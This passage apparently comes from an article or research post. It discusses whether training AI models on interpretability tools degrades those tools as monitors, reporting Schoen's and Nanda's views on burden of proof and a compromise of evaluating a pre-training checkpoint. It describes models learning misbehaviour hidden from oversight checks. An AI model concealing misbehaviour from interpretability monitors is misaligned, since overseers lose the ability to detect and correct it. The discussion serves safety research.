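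Schoen expects companies to use any technique that improves their products unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks companies should instead have to show that it doesn't. Nanda thinks outside researchers could demonstrate harmful effects easily enough, but adds that they would also have to show that the damaged test was important. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* suggests a compromise in which a company keeps the version of a model from before any training on interpretability tools, runs its evaluations on that version, and trusts the later version no more than the earlier one. The tools would still work on the earlier version, but evaluating it could not reveal misbehaviour that the model learned afterwards.
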